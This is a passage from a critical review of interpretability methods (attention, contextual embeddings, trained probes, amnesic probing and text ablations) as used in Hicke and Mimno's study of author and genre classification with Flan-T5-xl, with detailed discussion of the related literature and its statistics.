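Some of the failure came from how they prepared the data. They stripped punctuation and capital letters from the words before analysing the values, so this probe could not test whether either mattered. Stripping punctuation also seems to have fused words that a dash had separated, such as "stangersonwho" and "marillatwas", which appeared among the most influential words in the collection.

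The appendix also contains errors. The list of average Shapley values headed "Authorship" contains Carmilla, Poirot and Ackroyd, who belong to the genre novels, while the "Genre" list contains Deronda and Claypole, who belong to the author novels, so the headings are evidently swapped. The overall attention lists for authors are copies of the genre lists, including the pieces "GEN" and "RE" from the genre prompt. Hicke and Mimno's February preprint has the same errors. They do not affect the lists for individual authors, which contain the right characters.

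Shapley-type values can be more useful when researchers group words by a property they care about, because a list of individual words leaves them to guess what the words have in common. Beyer and Frassinelli (2025), in *Linguistic Features in German BERT*, studied a classifier of German newspaper articles using a collection that experts had already annotated for parts of speech, inflection, and phrase and clause structure. They could therefore relate the values to grammatical features. They found that the features known to matter in English also affected classification in German, as did some that seem specific to the language or the task.

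### Does high attention mean importance?

Even if Hicke and Mimno had removed the effect of frequency, they would still have to assume that a token matters to the output because it receives a lot of attention. Researchers argued over this assumption in 2019 and 2020. Most of their experiments used the bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word in both directions and then applies a single attention step to the results.

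Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing it should change the prediction. They tested both conditions on text classification, question answering and natural language inference.

For the first test, they ranked the words in each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In the classification tasks, the average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and the ranking from leaving words out, from 0.05 to 0.44. The gradient and leave-out rankings agreed with each other noticeably more than either did with attention.

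For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained model fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model put most of its weight on "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling that review's weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

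Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the second test. A model learns its attention weights together with its other weights, so replacing them by hand produces a combination that training never would have. And if another set of attention weights gives the same result, the original set isn't necessarily wrong, because attention can be an explanation without being the only one. Such alternatives are especially likely when a model combines 179 words, the average length of a review in one dataset, into a single number.

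They also checked whether the models needed learned attention. On news articles about business or world affairs, a model with learned attention had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of 0.964, and a model forced to give every word equal weight scored 0.960. The gap was larger on hospital records of diabetes, 0.775 against 0.706. Shuffling the attention weights is bound to have little effect on a model that doesn't need learned attention, so that result is not evidence about models that do need it.

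In another experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words are useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter also managed to train whole models that made similar predictions with different attention. However, the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's version, and it helped the simpler network much less than the original LSTM's weights did, with a score of 0.503 on the diabetes task.

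None of this justifies the assumption Hicke and Mimno need, that the most attended word is the one the prediction depends on. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the first test, on the agreement between rankings, convincing. Their own results show that attention can be useful and far from arbitrary, which is a weaker claim.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handled each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients in the classification tasks rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Attention is a better guide to a word's importance when the representation it weights contains only that word. The transformer Flan-T5-xl, however, mixes every token with every other in 24 successive encoder layers before cross-attention begins.

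Bastings and Filippova concluded from the debate that researchers who want to know which input words mattered for a prediction should use a method designed for that purpose. Gradient methods, for example, follow the whole computation from the input embeddings to the output. Convenience is little reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code. Bastings and Filippova also describe how Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to put little attention on certain words while still demonstrably relying on them, which shows that low attention does not prove a feature is unused.

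Attention probably matters more in Flan-T5-xl than in the LSTM classifiers, because the decoder has no other access to the sentence. Bastings and Filippova cite evidence from machine translation, where giving every word equal weight makes the output much worse. But we cannot identify the feature a model gets from a particular token just by knowing that the model needs its cross-attention.

### Weight that has no effect

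In transformers, some attention can have no effect on the output at all, because different weights can give the same average of the value lists. For example, if two tokens have identical value lists, moving weight from one to the other changes nothing. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, used a method from earlier work to separate out this ineffective part. They write the grid of attention weights *A* as a sum,

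$$A=A^{\parallel}+A^{\perp},\qquad A^{\parallel}V=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad AV=A^{\perp}V$$

and call the second part "effective attention", since only that part contributes to the result.

They fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks and compared ordinary attention with effective attention. BERT's inputs include separator tokens, which mark where a sentence ends. With ordinary attention, the separator was among the two most attended kinds of token in the final layer on four of the five tasks. With effective attention, it lost that position on all the tasks but one. Punctuation marks also received less attention, while nouns, verbs and pronouns received more. A researcher using ordinary attention would have overestimated how much the separators and punctuation contributed.

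The method would be of limited use for the literary-style study. An ineffective part is guaranteed only if the input has more tokens than a value list has entries (64 in T5), and many sentences of 20 to 50 words have fewer tokens than that. Sun and Marasović mention a related approach that applies to inputs of any length. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplied each attention weight by the size of the vector it applies to, and also found that BERT's separators and punctuation contributed little.

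Softmax partly explains why a model would put weight where it has no effect. It makes the weights of a head add up to 1, even when nothing in the sentence is useful to that head. If the value list at some position is close to zero, the surplus weight can go there without disturbing the result. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Hicke and Mimno cite a 2023 study by Xiao and colleagues, who found that the first words of a text act as sinks in decoder-only models.

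In the paper's list for the genre task, the placeholder has the second-highest total attention of all tokens, ahead of "the", although it occurs only once in each input. The top nine also include the colon, both pieces of "GENRE", the full stop, the comma and the dash. These tokens could be sinks with almost no effect, or they could be places where the encoder has gathered information about the whole sentence, in which case their effect would be large. The attention values are the same either way, so telling which is true would require the value lists.

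The tokens most distinctive of incorrect answers include many capitalised words, such as "But", "When" and "The", which are probably the first words of sentences. Hicke and Mimno relate this to attention sinks, suggesting that the model may pool its attention on the first word "when confused or uncertain". The design of the probe does not really support this, because the researchers supplied the wrong answers themselves, including on sentences that the model classifies correctly. The input also begins with "AUTHOR" or "GENRE", not with the first word of the sentence. Copying may better explain the attention to first words, since the model has to produce the first word of the sentence after the label, though that does not explain why a wrong label should increase this attention.

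Punctuation received a lot of attention in older models too. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) trained LSTM classifiers and added up the attention to each part of speech. On Yelp reviews, punctuation received 28.6% of the attention but made up only 11.0% of the tokens. On Amazon reviews, it received 34.0% of the attention with 10.5% of the tokens. Punctuation marks are unlikely to provide as much as a third of the evidence for whether a customer was pleased.

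Mohankumar and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the representations. They measured the cosine between each word's representation and the average for the text, where 1 means the same direction. On Yelp the mean was 0.53, compared with 0.14 for random directions. If the representations are alike and each contains a summary of the whole text, it makes little difference whether the weight goes to "delicious" or to a full stop.

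They then trained a second model with a penalty for similar representations. On Yelp, the cosine fell to 0.06 and punctuation lost most of its attention, but accuracy fell only from 95.60% to 95.40%. A classifier can evidently do this task without paying much attention to punctuation. The first model may still have used punctuation, since the two models could have learned different features, but its attention values are poor evidence that it did.

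### Separators in a test for Alzheimer's disease

A medical study shows how easily a high attention value can lead to a claim about a feature. In *Comparing Pre-trained and Feature-Based Models for Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease*, Balagopalan, Eyre and colleagues (2021) used transcripts of 156 people describing a picture, half of whom had the disease. They fine-tuned BERT to distinguish the two groups and reached 83.3% accuracy on people whose transcripts they had not used in training. They marked the start and end of every utterance with special tokens.

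To interpret the classifier, Balagopalan and colleagues examined visualizations of its attention, concentrating on the token whose final representation feeds the classification layer. Some of the attention went to words for things in the picture, such as "water" and "boy", which earlier clinical research had identified as informative. Some also went to "uh" and "um", and some to the separators. They thought attending to the separators amounted to roughly counting the utterances.

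The idea is plausible, since the number of utterances might well differ between the groups, but high attention to separators does not show that BERT counts them. Attention computes a weighted average, which is a poor way to count. Suppose that a separator gets five times the weight of any other token. The separators together then receive a third of the attention in a transcript with 10 separators and 100 other tokens, and also in one with 20 separators and 200 other tokens. Their share reflects the average length of an utterance more than the number of utterances. Other parts of BERT might still be able to count.

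The same pictures could also appear if the separators are sinks, as they partly seem to be in Sun and Marasović's BERT models, or if they contain information about the words around them. Balagopalan and colleagues' own comparison of the two groups also gives the counting idea little support. Of the hundreds of features they measured, 13 differed significantly after correction for multiple tests, and the number of utterances was not among them.

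They did not test the idea by changing the transcripts. One way to do this would be to add separators that split some utterances in two, leaving the words unchanged. If the classifier counts utterances, its predictions should shift toward the class it associates with a higher count. If they stay the same, the attention to the separators must have some other explanation.

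## Contextual embeddings and trained probes as evidence

A ranking of attended tokens treats every "hand" alike, whether it means a sailor or part of a clock. But authors may differ in how they use a word as well as in how often they use it. Contextual embeddings vary with the surrounding words, so they may reveal such differences. Hicke and Mimno used them to test whether the way an author uses words helps Flan-T5-xl to recognise that author.

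### From embeddings to correlations

Hicke and Mimno ran each training sentence through the encoder of the base model (Flan-T5-xl before they fine-tuned it) and took every word's embeddings from the last four layers. They averaged these across the layers, and across tokens if the word had several, to get one vector per occurrence. They then averaged each author's vectors for a word, so Dickens and Woolf each had their own vector for "lamp". Finally, they averaged these vectors across the authors who used the word to get one for its typical usage.

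They compared lists by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is a dot product. The bottom multiplies the sizes of the two lists, each size being the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An author's similarity to typical usage is then

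$$S_c=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w\in V_c}\cos(e_{c,w},\bar e_w)$$

where *V* is the vocabulary of all the training sentences, *V*<sub>c</sub> is the set of words that author *c* used, *e*<sub>c,w</sub> is the author's list for the word *w*, and *ē*<sub>w</sub> is the typical list. A word that the author never used counts as zero.

Hicke and Mimno also scored how closely an author's test sentences match the training sentences. For each test sentence, they averaged the cosines between its words' embeddings and the author's own lists for those words, then added up the averages across all the author's test sentences.

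Hicke and Mimno correlated both scores with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on each author. The correlation was −0.57 for similarity to typical usage and 0.66 for similarity between test and training sentences. The model tended to do better on authors whose usage was less typical, and on authors whose usage was more consistent between the two sets of sentences. Neither correlation was significant for genres (*p* above 0.6 and above 0.8). The researchers suggest that contextual usage helps the model tell authors apart but may help less with genres, perhaps because each genre includes many authors with their own habits.

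The author correlations are unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.005 and *p* < 0.0005), but they are imprecise, with approximate 95% intervals of −0.78 to −0.24 and 0.37 to 0.83. The harder problem is working out what the two scores measure.

### Usage or vocabulary?

Scoring unused words as zero mixes an author's vocabulary with the author's usage. The formula for *S*<sub>c</sub> can be rewritten as

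$$S_c=\frac{|V_c|}{|V|}\times\text{(average cosine over the words the author used)}$$

so an author can get a low score just by using fewer different words. Take one author who uses 40% of the vocabulary with an average cosine of 0.85, and another who uses 30% with an average of 0.95. Their scores are 0.34 and 0.285. The second author counts as the more unusual, despite using words in a more typical way.

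Differences in vocabulary size could easily outweigh differences in usage. By Hicke and Mimno's count, the authors' vocabularies range from 5,152 to 8,189 words, a ratio of about 1.6. For usage to matter as much, the average cosine would have to range from, say, 0.6 to 0.95. The correlation of −0.57 may therefore mainly reflect the model doing better on authors with smaller vocabularies.

Rare words distort the score in another way. If only one author uses a word, the typical list is that author's own list, and the cosine is exactly 1. The name "Sowerberry" therefore makes Dickens look more typical. The effect weakens as more authors use the word but doesn't vanish. For example, if two authors' lists for a word are the same size and have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, each still has a cosine of 0.89 with their average.

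A cleaner score would cover only words that every author uses, with the same number of occurrences from each author, because an average over three occurrences is much noisier than one over three hundred. The researchers could then report vocabulary size separately and check whether it or the score predicts accuracy.

The correlation of 0.66 also has an explanation that doesn't involve contextual usage. Most test sentences come from novels used in training, so characters, settings and subjects recur. An author who keeps writing the same sort of book will have similar test and training sentences, and should be easy for almost any classifier to identify. The study also tested a support vector machine, which cannot use context. If that classifier's accuracy by author follows the two scores as closely as Flan-T5-xl's does, contextual usage is not needed to explain the correlations. Hicke and Mimno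 don't report this check.

### The wrong model, and too few genres

The embeddings come from the base model and the accuracies from the fine-tuned one. If the question is about the novels, this makes sense because the base model provides a more independent measure. Fine-tuning trains the model to tell the authors apart, so the fine-tuned model's embeddings would partly reflect how well it had learned to do so, and correlating them with its accuracy would be close to circular.

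The base model is a poor choice if the question is what the fine-tuned model relies on, because fine-tuning might merge two uses of "hand" that the base model separates, or separate two that it merges. Later work on a different problem, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), shows that internal measurements can carry over imperfectly. It tests classifiers that detect unsafe requests from a model's activations. Four of these, fitted on base models, wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. When applied to distilled versions of the same models, which had undergone further training, they flagged 38% to 68%.

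Even embeddings from the fine-tuned model would provide only a correlation, not evidence of reliance.

The genre result is weaker still because it rests on five data points. The test for a correlation *r* among *n* classes uses

$$t=\frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

A correlation has to exceed about 0.38 in size to reach *p* < 0.05 with 27 authors, and about 0.88 with five genres. The correlation of −0.57 across the 27 authors is highly significant, but the same value across five genres would have a *p*-value of about 0.32. Even a measured correlation of zero across five genres would be compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.88 to 0.88. The study therefore provides almost no evidence that contextual usage matters less for genre than for authorship.

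### Training a probe

Cosines between averaged embeddings measure differences in usage without identifying them. To look for a particular property, such as tense, researchers usually train a probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for parts of speech, using embeddings from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. They ran 39,832 sentences through ELMo, recorded the embedding *h* of each word and fitted a classifier:

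$$p(y\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

The matrix *A* has one row for each of 45 grammatical tags, and *b* adds a constant to each tag's score. Training adjusts only *A* and *b*, leaving ELMo unchanged. On sentences not used in training, this linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units between the embedding and the tags reached 97.3%.

A probe can score highly because the embeddings make parts of speech easy to recover, or because it has learned from its training sentences which tag goes with which word. To separate these explanations, Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo's embeddings cannot contain these tags, so a probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. The linear probe scored 71.2% on this task and the more complex one scored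 92.8%.

Selectivity is the difference between the real and control scores. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the complex one, although both did equally well on the real tagging task. Shrinking the extra layer to 10 units raised the complex probe's selectivity to 16.6 and left its accuracy at 97.2%. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A researcher looking only at accuracy might have wrongly concluded that the first layer represents grammar better.

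*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that the control task is unlike real language. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is simply to memorise each word's tag. Selectivity therefore measures how badly a probe memorises, which is only part of what a researcher wants to know. The check is still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a way to judge whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation.

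A linear probe may also fail to find information only because it is in a form the probe cannot use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers have recovered sentence structure more accurately with a non-linear probe than with comparable linear ones, in several languages.

For a classifier of novels, it would also be sensible to compare any probe with a classifier that uses only the words. The study of unsafe requests made this comparison using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe request scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The best word-based classifier reached 0.728, and the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. But the probes' advantage shrank on requests written by other people.

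Probes for properties of whole texts seem especially prone to this kind of failure. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that grade language learners' proficiency from their writing. Their average agreement with the true grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.587 on texts from the collections used in training and 0.379 on texts from other collections. The probes had apparently picked up cues such as a text's language and topic. A probe for literary style could similarly pick up topics such as whaling or country houses, so it would at least need testing on novels withheld from training.

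### Encoded but not needed

Even a probe that passes all these checks may have found a property that the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, investigated this with models trained for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a large dataset, they picked 69,652 training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help a model choose between answers.

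They trained one set of models on these past-tense pairs and another on the same number of ordinary pairs, then trained probes to recover tense from both. For an LSTM that averaged its states over the sentence, the probe scored 82.93% after ordinary training and 82.79% after past-tense training, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for the number of the subject and object (singular or plural) were similar. The models encoded these properties about as well when the properties didn't help with the task.

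Much of the information came from pre-training. These models started with word embeddings learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these embeddings with random numbers and trained the LSTM on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense dropped from 82.48% to 61.4%. Pre-training probably contributes even more in Flan-T5-xl, which starts fine-tuning with all its layers already trained. A probe that finds tense in the fine-tuned classifier could be detecting information from pre-training that fine-tuning did not change.

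A parser had sorted the sentences in the past-tense dataset, and its labels agreed with the standard ones only 89% of the time, so the dataset was not perfectly uniform. Ravichander and colleagues also ran an artificial version without such errors, in which the task was to decide whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random place after the first letter in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it with accuracy far above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information while doing the task equally well. By that reasoning, a model with 3 billion weights has room for a great deal of information that it does not use.

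A model can also fail to use information it needs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a language model gave the wrong value for a variable, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

### Removing a property from the embeddings

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe into an intervention. They removed a property from BERT's embeddings and measured whether BERT got worse at predicting words. First, they trained a linear classifier to recognise the property. A classifier that separates two classes does so along some direction *w*, and subtracting the part of an embedding that lies in this direction gives

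$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Since *w*·*h*′ is always zero, that classifier can no longer predict the property from the embedding. Another classifier may still detect it along a different direction, so they repeated the procedure until a new classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered embeddings to BERT's word-prediction layer.

Removing anything from an embedding may do damage, so they also removed equal numbers of random directions. The table gives their results for visible words, where BERT's original accuracy was about 94%.

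| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

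The probes recovered phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it a lot, mainly for function words. In sentences the researchers inspected, the model predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a".

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy had no significant correlation with a property's importance (0.085, *p* = 0.871). Like the genre correlations, this result rests on too few points. It covers six properties, and a rank correlation across six points has to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that probe accuracy doesn't show importance, because a probe finds them and the prediction layer doesn't need them, though BERT may have used them in an earlier layer.

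The large drop in accuracy after removing grammatical relations is limited evidence that they matter, because the removal took out 738 of the embeddings' 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead of visible ones, both kinds of removal left an accuracy of 4.67%, so that version of the experiment gave no evidence that grammatical relations mattered.

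Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for grammatical relations and both sets of parts of speech. With the original method, random removal now did more harm than removing the property in two of the three cases. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, found by comparing the average embedding of that class with the average of the rest. Removing grammatical relations this way cut word prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 79.49%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 93.98%. With a third method, LEACE, accuracy was 86.82% after removing grammatical relations and 93.71% after random removal. The results still supported the conclusion that BERT uses grammatical relations, but accuracy fell by only about 15 points with mean projection and 7 with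 LEACE, compared with 87 originally, so most of the original drop came from the method of removal.

None of the removal methods in these experiments guarantees that the property is completely gone. They remove only what a linear classifier can find, and Elazar and colleagues found that later layers could rebuild much of what they had removed from an earlier one. The methods may also remove information that is only correlated with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. As a check, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, which restored most of the lost accuracy, though not all of it for grammatical relations.

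The same approach could test whether Flan-T5-xl uses narrative person to identify authors. A researcher could find the directions in the fine-tuned encoder's output that separate first-person from third-person narration, remove them, and see whether the model identifies fewer authors correctly than after removing the same number of random directions. Hicke and Mimno did not run this test.

Newer experiments show the same gap between what a probe detects and what a larger model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and splits it into many smaller components. Removing components that were important to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for components important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap also depends on how the probe is fitted. In *Pretty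 Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted without a penalty on large weights could decode a variable, but the directions they found failed intervention tests. Probes fitted with the penalty found directions close to those identified by an intervention-based method.

### Probe accuracy and grammar in 32 models

If probes reveal how a model handles grammar, we might expect models with better probe scores to be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion weights, including GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and four sizes of T5.

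Their probes looked for dependency trees, which link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. The main probe, the structural probe, applies a matrix *B* to the embeddings so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the tree:

$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\approx d_{ij}$$

A simple algorithm then builds a tree from the predicted distances, and the score is the proportion of correct links. A variant restricts the form of the matrix, and a third probe predicts which word each word depends on, so it must also predict the direction of each link. Agarwal and colleagues trained the structural and head-word probes on every layer and kept the best layer for each model, but they trained the variant only on the structural probe's best layer.

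Hicke and Mimno's literary study averaged layers 21 to 24, which may not be where differences in sentence structure are easiest to detect. In the 3-billion-weight T5, a close relative of Flan-T5-xl, most layers gave poor syntax trees, but layer 13 got more than 70% of the links right.

Agarwal and colleagues measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other has a single error. One pair is "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence ending in "donates". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The pairs form 67 sets of 1,000, grouped into 13 grammatical phenomena.

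They then fitted a straight line predicting each model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score:

| Probe | Slope | *p* | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, restricted matrix | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Adjusted *R*² estimates the share of the variation that the line explains, and it can fall below zero when the line explains nothing. The best probe accounted for about 5% of the differences between models. When the 13 phenomena were tested separately, with a correction for multiple tests, the relationship was significant only for anaphor agreement (choosing "herself" over "himself", for example), and only with the two structural probes.

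Even that result may be spurious. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older set of embeddings that ignore context. This probe should contain almost no information about sentence structure, yet it predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms with an adjusted *R*² of 0.299, about as high as the structural probe's 0.268 for anaphor agreement. Better models may simply have better embeddings in general, which would improve both scores. The literary study has no equivalent control, such as vocabulary size, for its correlations of −0.57 and 0.66.

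A comparison of whole models could miss a connection at the level of sentences, so the researchers also compared results sentence by sentence. For four difficult sets, they identified the link that should decide the answer, such as the one between "guests" and "donate", and checked whether the structural probe found it in the sentences where the model chose correctly. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, which is about what unrelated outcomes would produce. For example, if a probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and a model independently gets 70% of pairs right, the two outcomes will match 54% of the time.

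They also compared the probe's tree scores for the pairs each model got right with those for the pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right.

These results are strong evidence against using a tree probe's score to predict how well a model handles grammar, but weaker evidence about whether models use tree structure. With 32 models whose overall BLiMP scores are fairly close together, the analysis could miss a moderate correlation. There could also be no correlation even if every model depended on trees, because all 32 may encode enough structure to do the task and their BLiMP scores may differ for other reasons. Agarwal and colleagues argue that their negative finding "preempts" the question of causation, but only an intervention could settle it.

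The result may also be specific to trees. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes probes trained to recognise whether a sentence is grammatical, without recovering its structure. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the BLiMP sets in Pythia-14m, the smallest of 25 models, and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B. They generally did better in larger models. A model may distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that has little to do with linguists' syntax trees.

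## Removing punctuation, capitals, pronouns and word order: results and the argument built on them

Attention values and embeddings describe what happens inside a model while it processes ordinary text. To find out what its predictions depend on, researchers have to change something, and the text is the easiest thing to change. Hicke and Mimno took models that had learned from normal sentences, edited one feature of the test sentences at a time, and recorded how much accuracy fell. Researchers usually call this syntactic ablation, although punctuation and capital letters are not strictly syntax. It is a test-time ablation because only the test sentences were edited.

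### The edits

The study's example is the lamp sentence from *Oliver Twist*. In the table, STOP and PROPN stand for markers that the researchers wrote in angle brackets.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove capitals | said Mrs. Sowerberry: taking up | said mrs. sowerberry: taking up |
| Remove punctuation | your bed's under the counter | your beds under the counter |
| Mask proper nouns | said Mrs. Sowerberry | said Mrs. PROPN |
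| Mask all stop words | your bed's under the counter | STOP bed'STOP STOP STOP counter |
| Mask pronouns only | Then come with me | Then come with STOP |
| Shuffle the words | the whole sentence | way said up dirty the dim Sowerberry: bed's leading … |

The stop words come from a standard English list. Hicke and Mimno masked all of them at once, then masked each of nine classes separately, such as pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions. They print no example of the pronoun edit, so that row of the table was made by applying their word list. In the lamp sentence, masking all stop words replaces 12 of the 25 words (counting "bed's" as two). Masking pronouns replaces only "me", because they class "your" as a determiner.

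Sentences were shuffled by splitting them at the spaces and putting the pieces in random order, so punctuation marks stayed attached to their words. A final version of the test set combined all the modifications.

### Losses on withheld novels

Hicke and Mimno focus on the withheld novels, which supplied 2,727 test sentences for authors and 300 for genres. Without capitals or punctuation, the Flan-T5 models and Llama were slightly less accurate at naming authors, but their accuracy on genres hardly changed or even improved. Hicke and Mimno therefore conclude that these features may carry information about authorship but do not indicate genre.

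The contrast is weaker than it looks because the genre test is small. If an edit switched a tenth of the answers between right and wrong, with no tendency in either direction, chance alone would typically move accuracy by about 0.6 points in the author test and 1.8 points in the genre test. A real loss of two points would therefore be easy to miss in the genre test, although it would be noticeable in the author test.

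Masking proper nouns lowered accuracy by an average of 9.28% for Llama and 4.02% for Flan-T5-xl, apparently across the two tasks. Hicke and Mimno call this effect relatively small and suggest that names are usually specific to one novel. The article doesn't make clear whether the figures are percentage points or proportions of the original accuracy, and the size of the effect depends on which is meant. The models' accuracy on unedited text averaged about 37% across the two tasks, so a drop of 9.28 percentage points would be about a quarter of Llama's accuracy, while a proportional drop of 9.28% would be only about three and a half points.

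A larger loss for Llama makes sense if it had memorised some of the novels, since it could then link a name like "Harvey" with Kipling without fine-tuning. Flan-T5-xl's loss may come from place names that recur in an author's books, or from the effect of the marker itself.

Masking all the stop words and shuffling the words caused the largest drops in performance in every language model. Flan-T5-xl did better than the support vector machine (SVM) on normal text, but worse on shuffled sentences in both tasks. Shuffling doesn't affect the SVM because it only counts words.

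Hicke and Mimno take this as evidence that the models rely heavily on sequence-level information. But the SVM's score shows that the words alone, regardless of order, contain enough information to do better than Flan-T5-xl did. Flan-T5-xl may have learned less from individual words than the SVM did, which would support their conclusion. Or it may have learned as much but been unable to apply it to a scrambled sentence, in which case part of the drop in performance comes from the strangeness of the text.

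### Masking random words instead

Masking every stop word removes a large part of a sentence, so masking the same number of any other words might do as much damage. To check this on the two best models, Hicke and Mimno masked as many randomly chosen words in each sentence as it had stop words.

Accuracy was even lower than with the stop words masked, by about 8% for Llama and 0.5% for Flan-T5-xl on withheld novels. The paper concludes that language models use less frequent words at least as much as common ones. This is notable because stylometry has emphasised common function words since Mosteller and Wallace.

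The control probably understates the difference, because the random words seem to come from the whole sentence and so include stop words. In the lamp sentence, a random choice of 12 words would include about six stop words. If the effects of individual words add up, masking 12 non-stop words instead would nearly double the difference, to about 15% for Llama and 1% for Flan-T5-xl.

Even then, the gap for Flan-T5-xl would be small enough to be due to chance. Masking stop words hurt this model about as much as masking the same number of other words. Llama's larger gap may have more to do with memory than with style, since a word like "Sowerberry" identifies a memorized passage far better than "the" does.

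Hicke and Mimno describe only one random version of the test set. By contrast, *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of how audio-language models judge cognitive impairment, compares each of its four main ablations with 20 matched random ones. An ablation with no special effect would outdo all 20 with a probability of 1 in 21. One version is probably enough for Hicke and Mimno's author task, because each of the 2,727 sentences gets its own random words. Chance can affect the genre results more, because that task has only 300 sentences.

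Retrained models also provide no evidence that function words have special status. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained separate small GPT-2 models from scratch for each of eight authors, including Dickens, Jane Austen and Mark Twain. They then attributed each held-out book to the author whose model predicted it best. On unmasked text, every attribution was correct. They had put all the text in lower case, so the method did not need capital letters, though it used whole books instead of single sentences.

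Next, Stropkay and colleagues replaced all function words with a marker and trained new models on the result, so that the marker was part of the training text. These models reliably distinguished six of the eight authors. When they replaced the content words instead, the models reliably distinguished five. The two kinds of model did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.100), but both did significantly worse than models trained on the full text. Function words and content words therefore each contain a good deal of information about these authors, but neither contains all of it.

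They also replaced every word with its part of speech, which keeps the order of grammatical categories but removes the words. The models trained on this text reliably distinguished only three authors. Grammatical order alone seems to contain little information about authorship, at least for models this small. If Flan-T5-xl depends on word order, it may depend on which words occur together, and shuffling destroys those combinations as well as the grammar.

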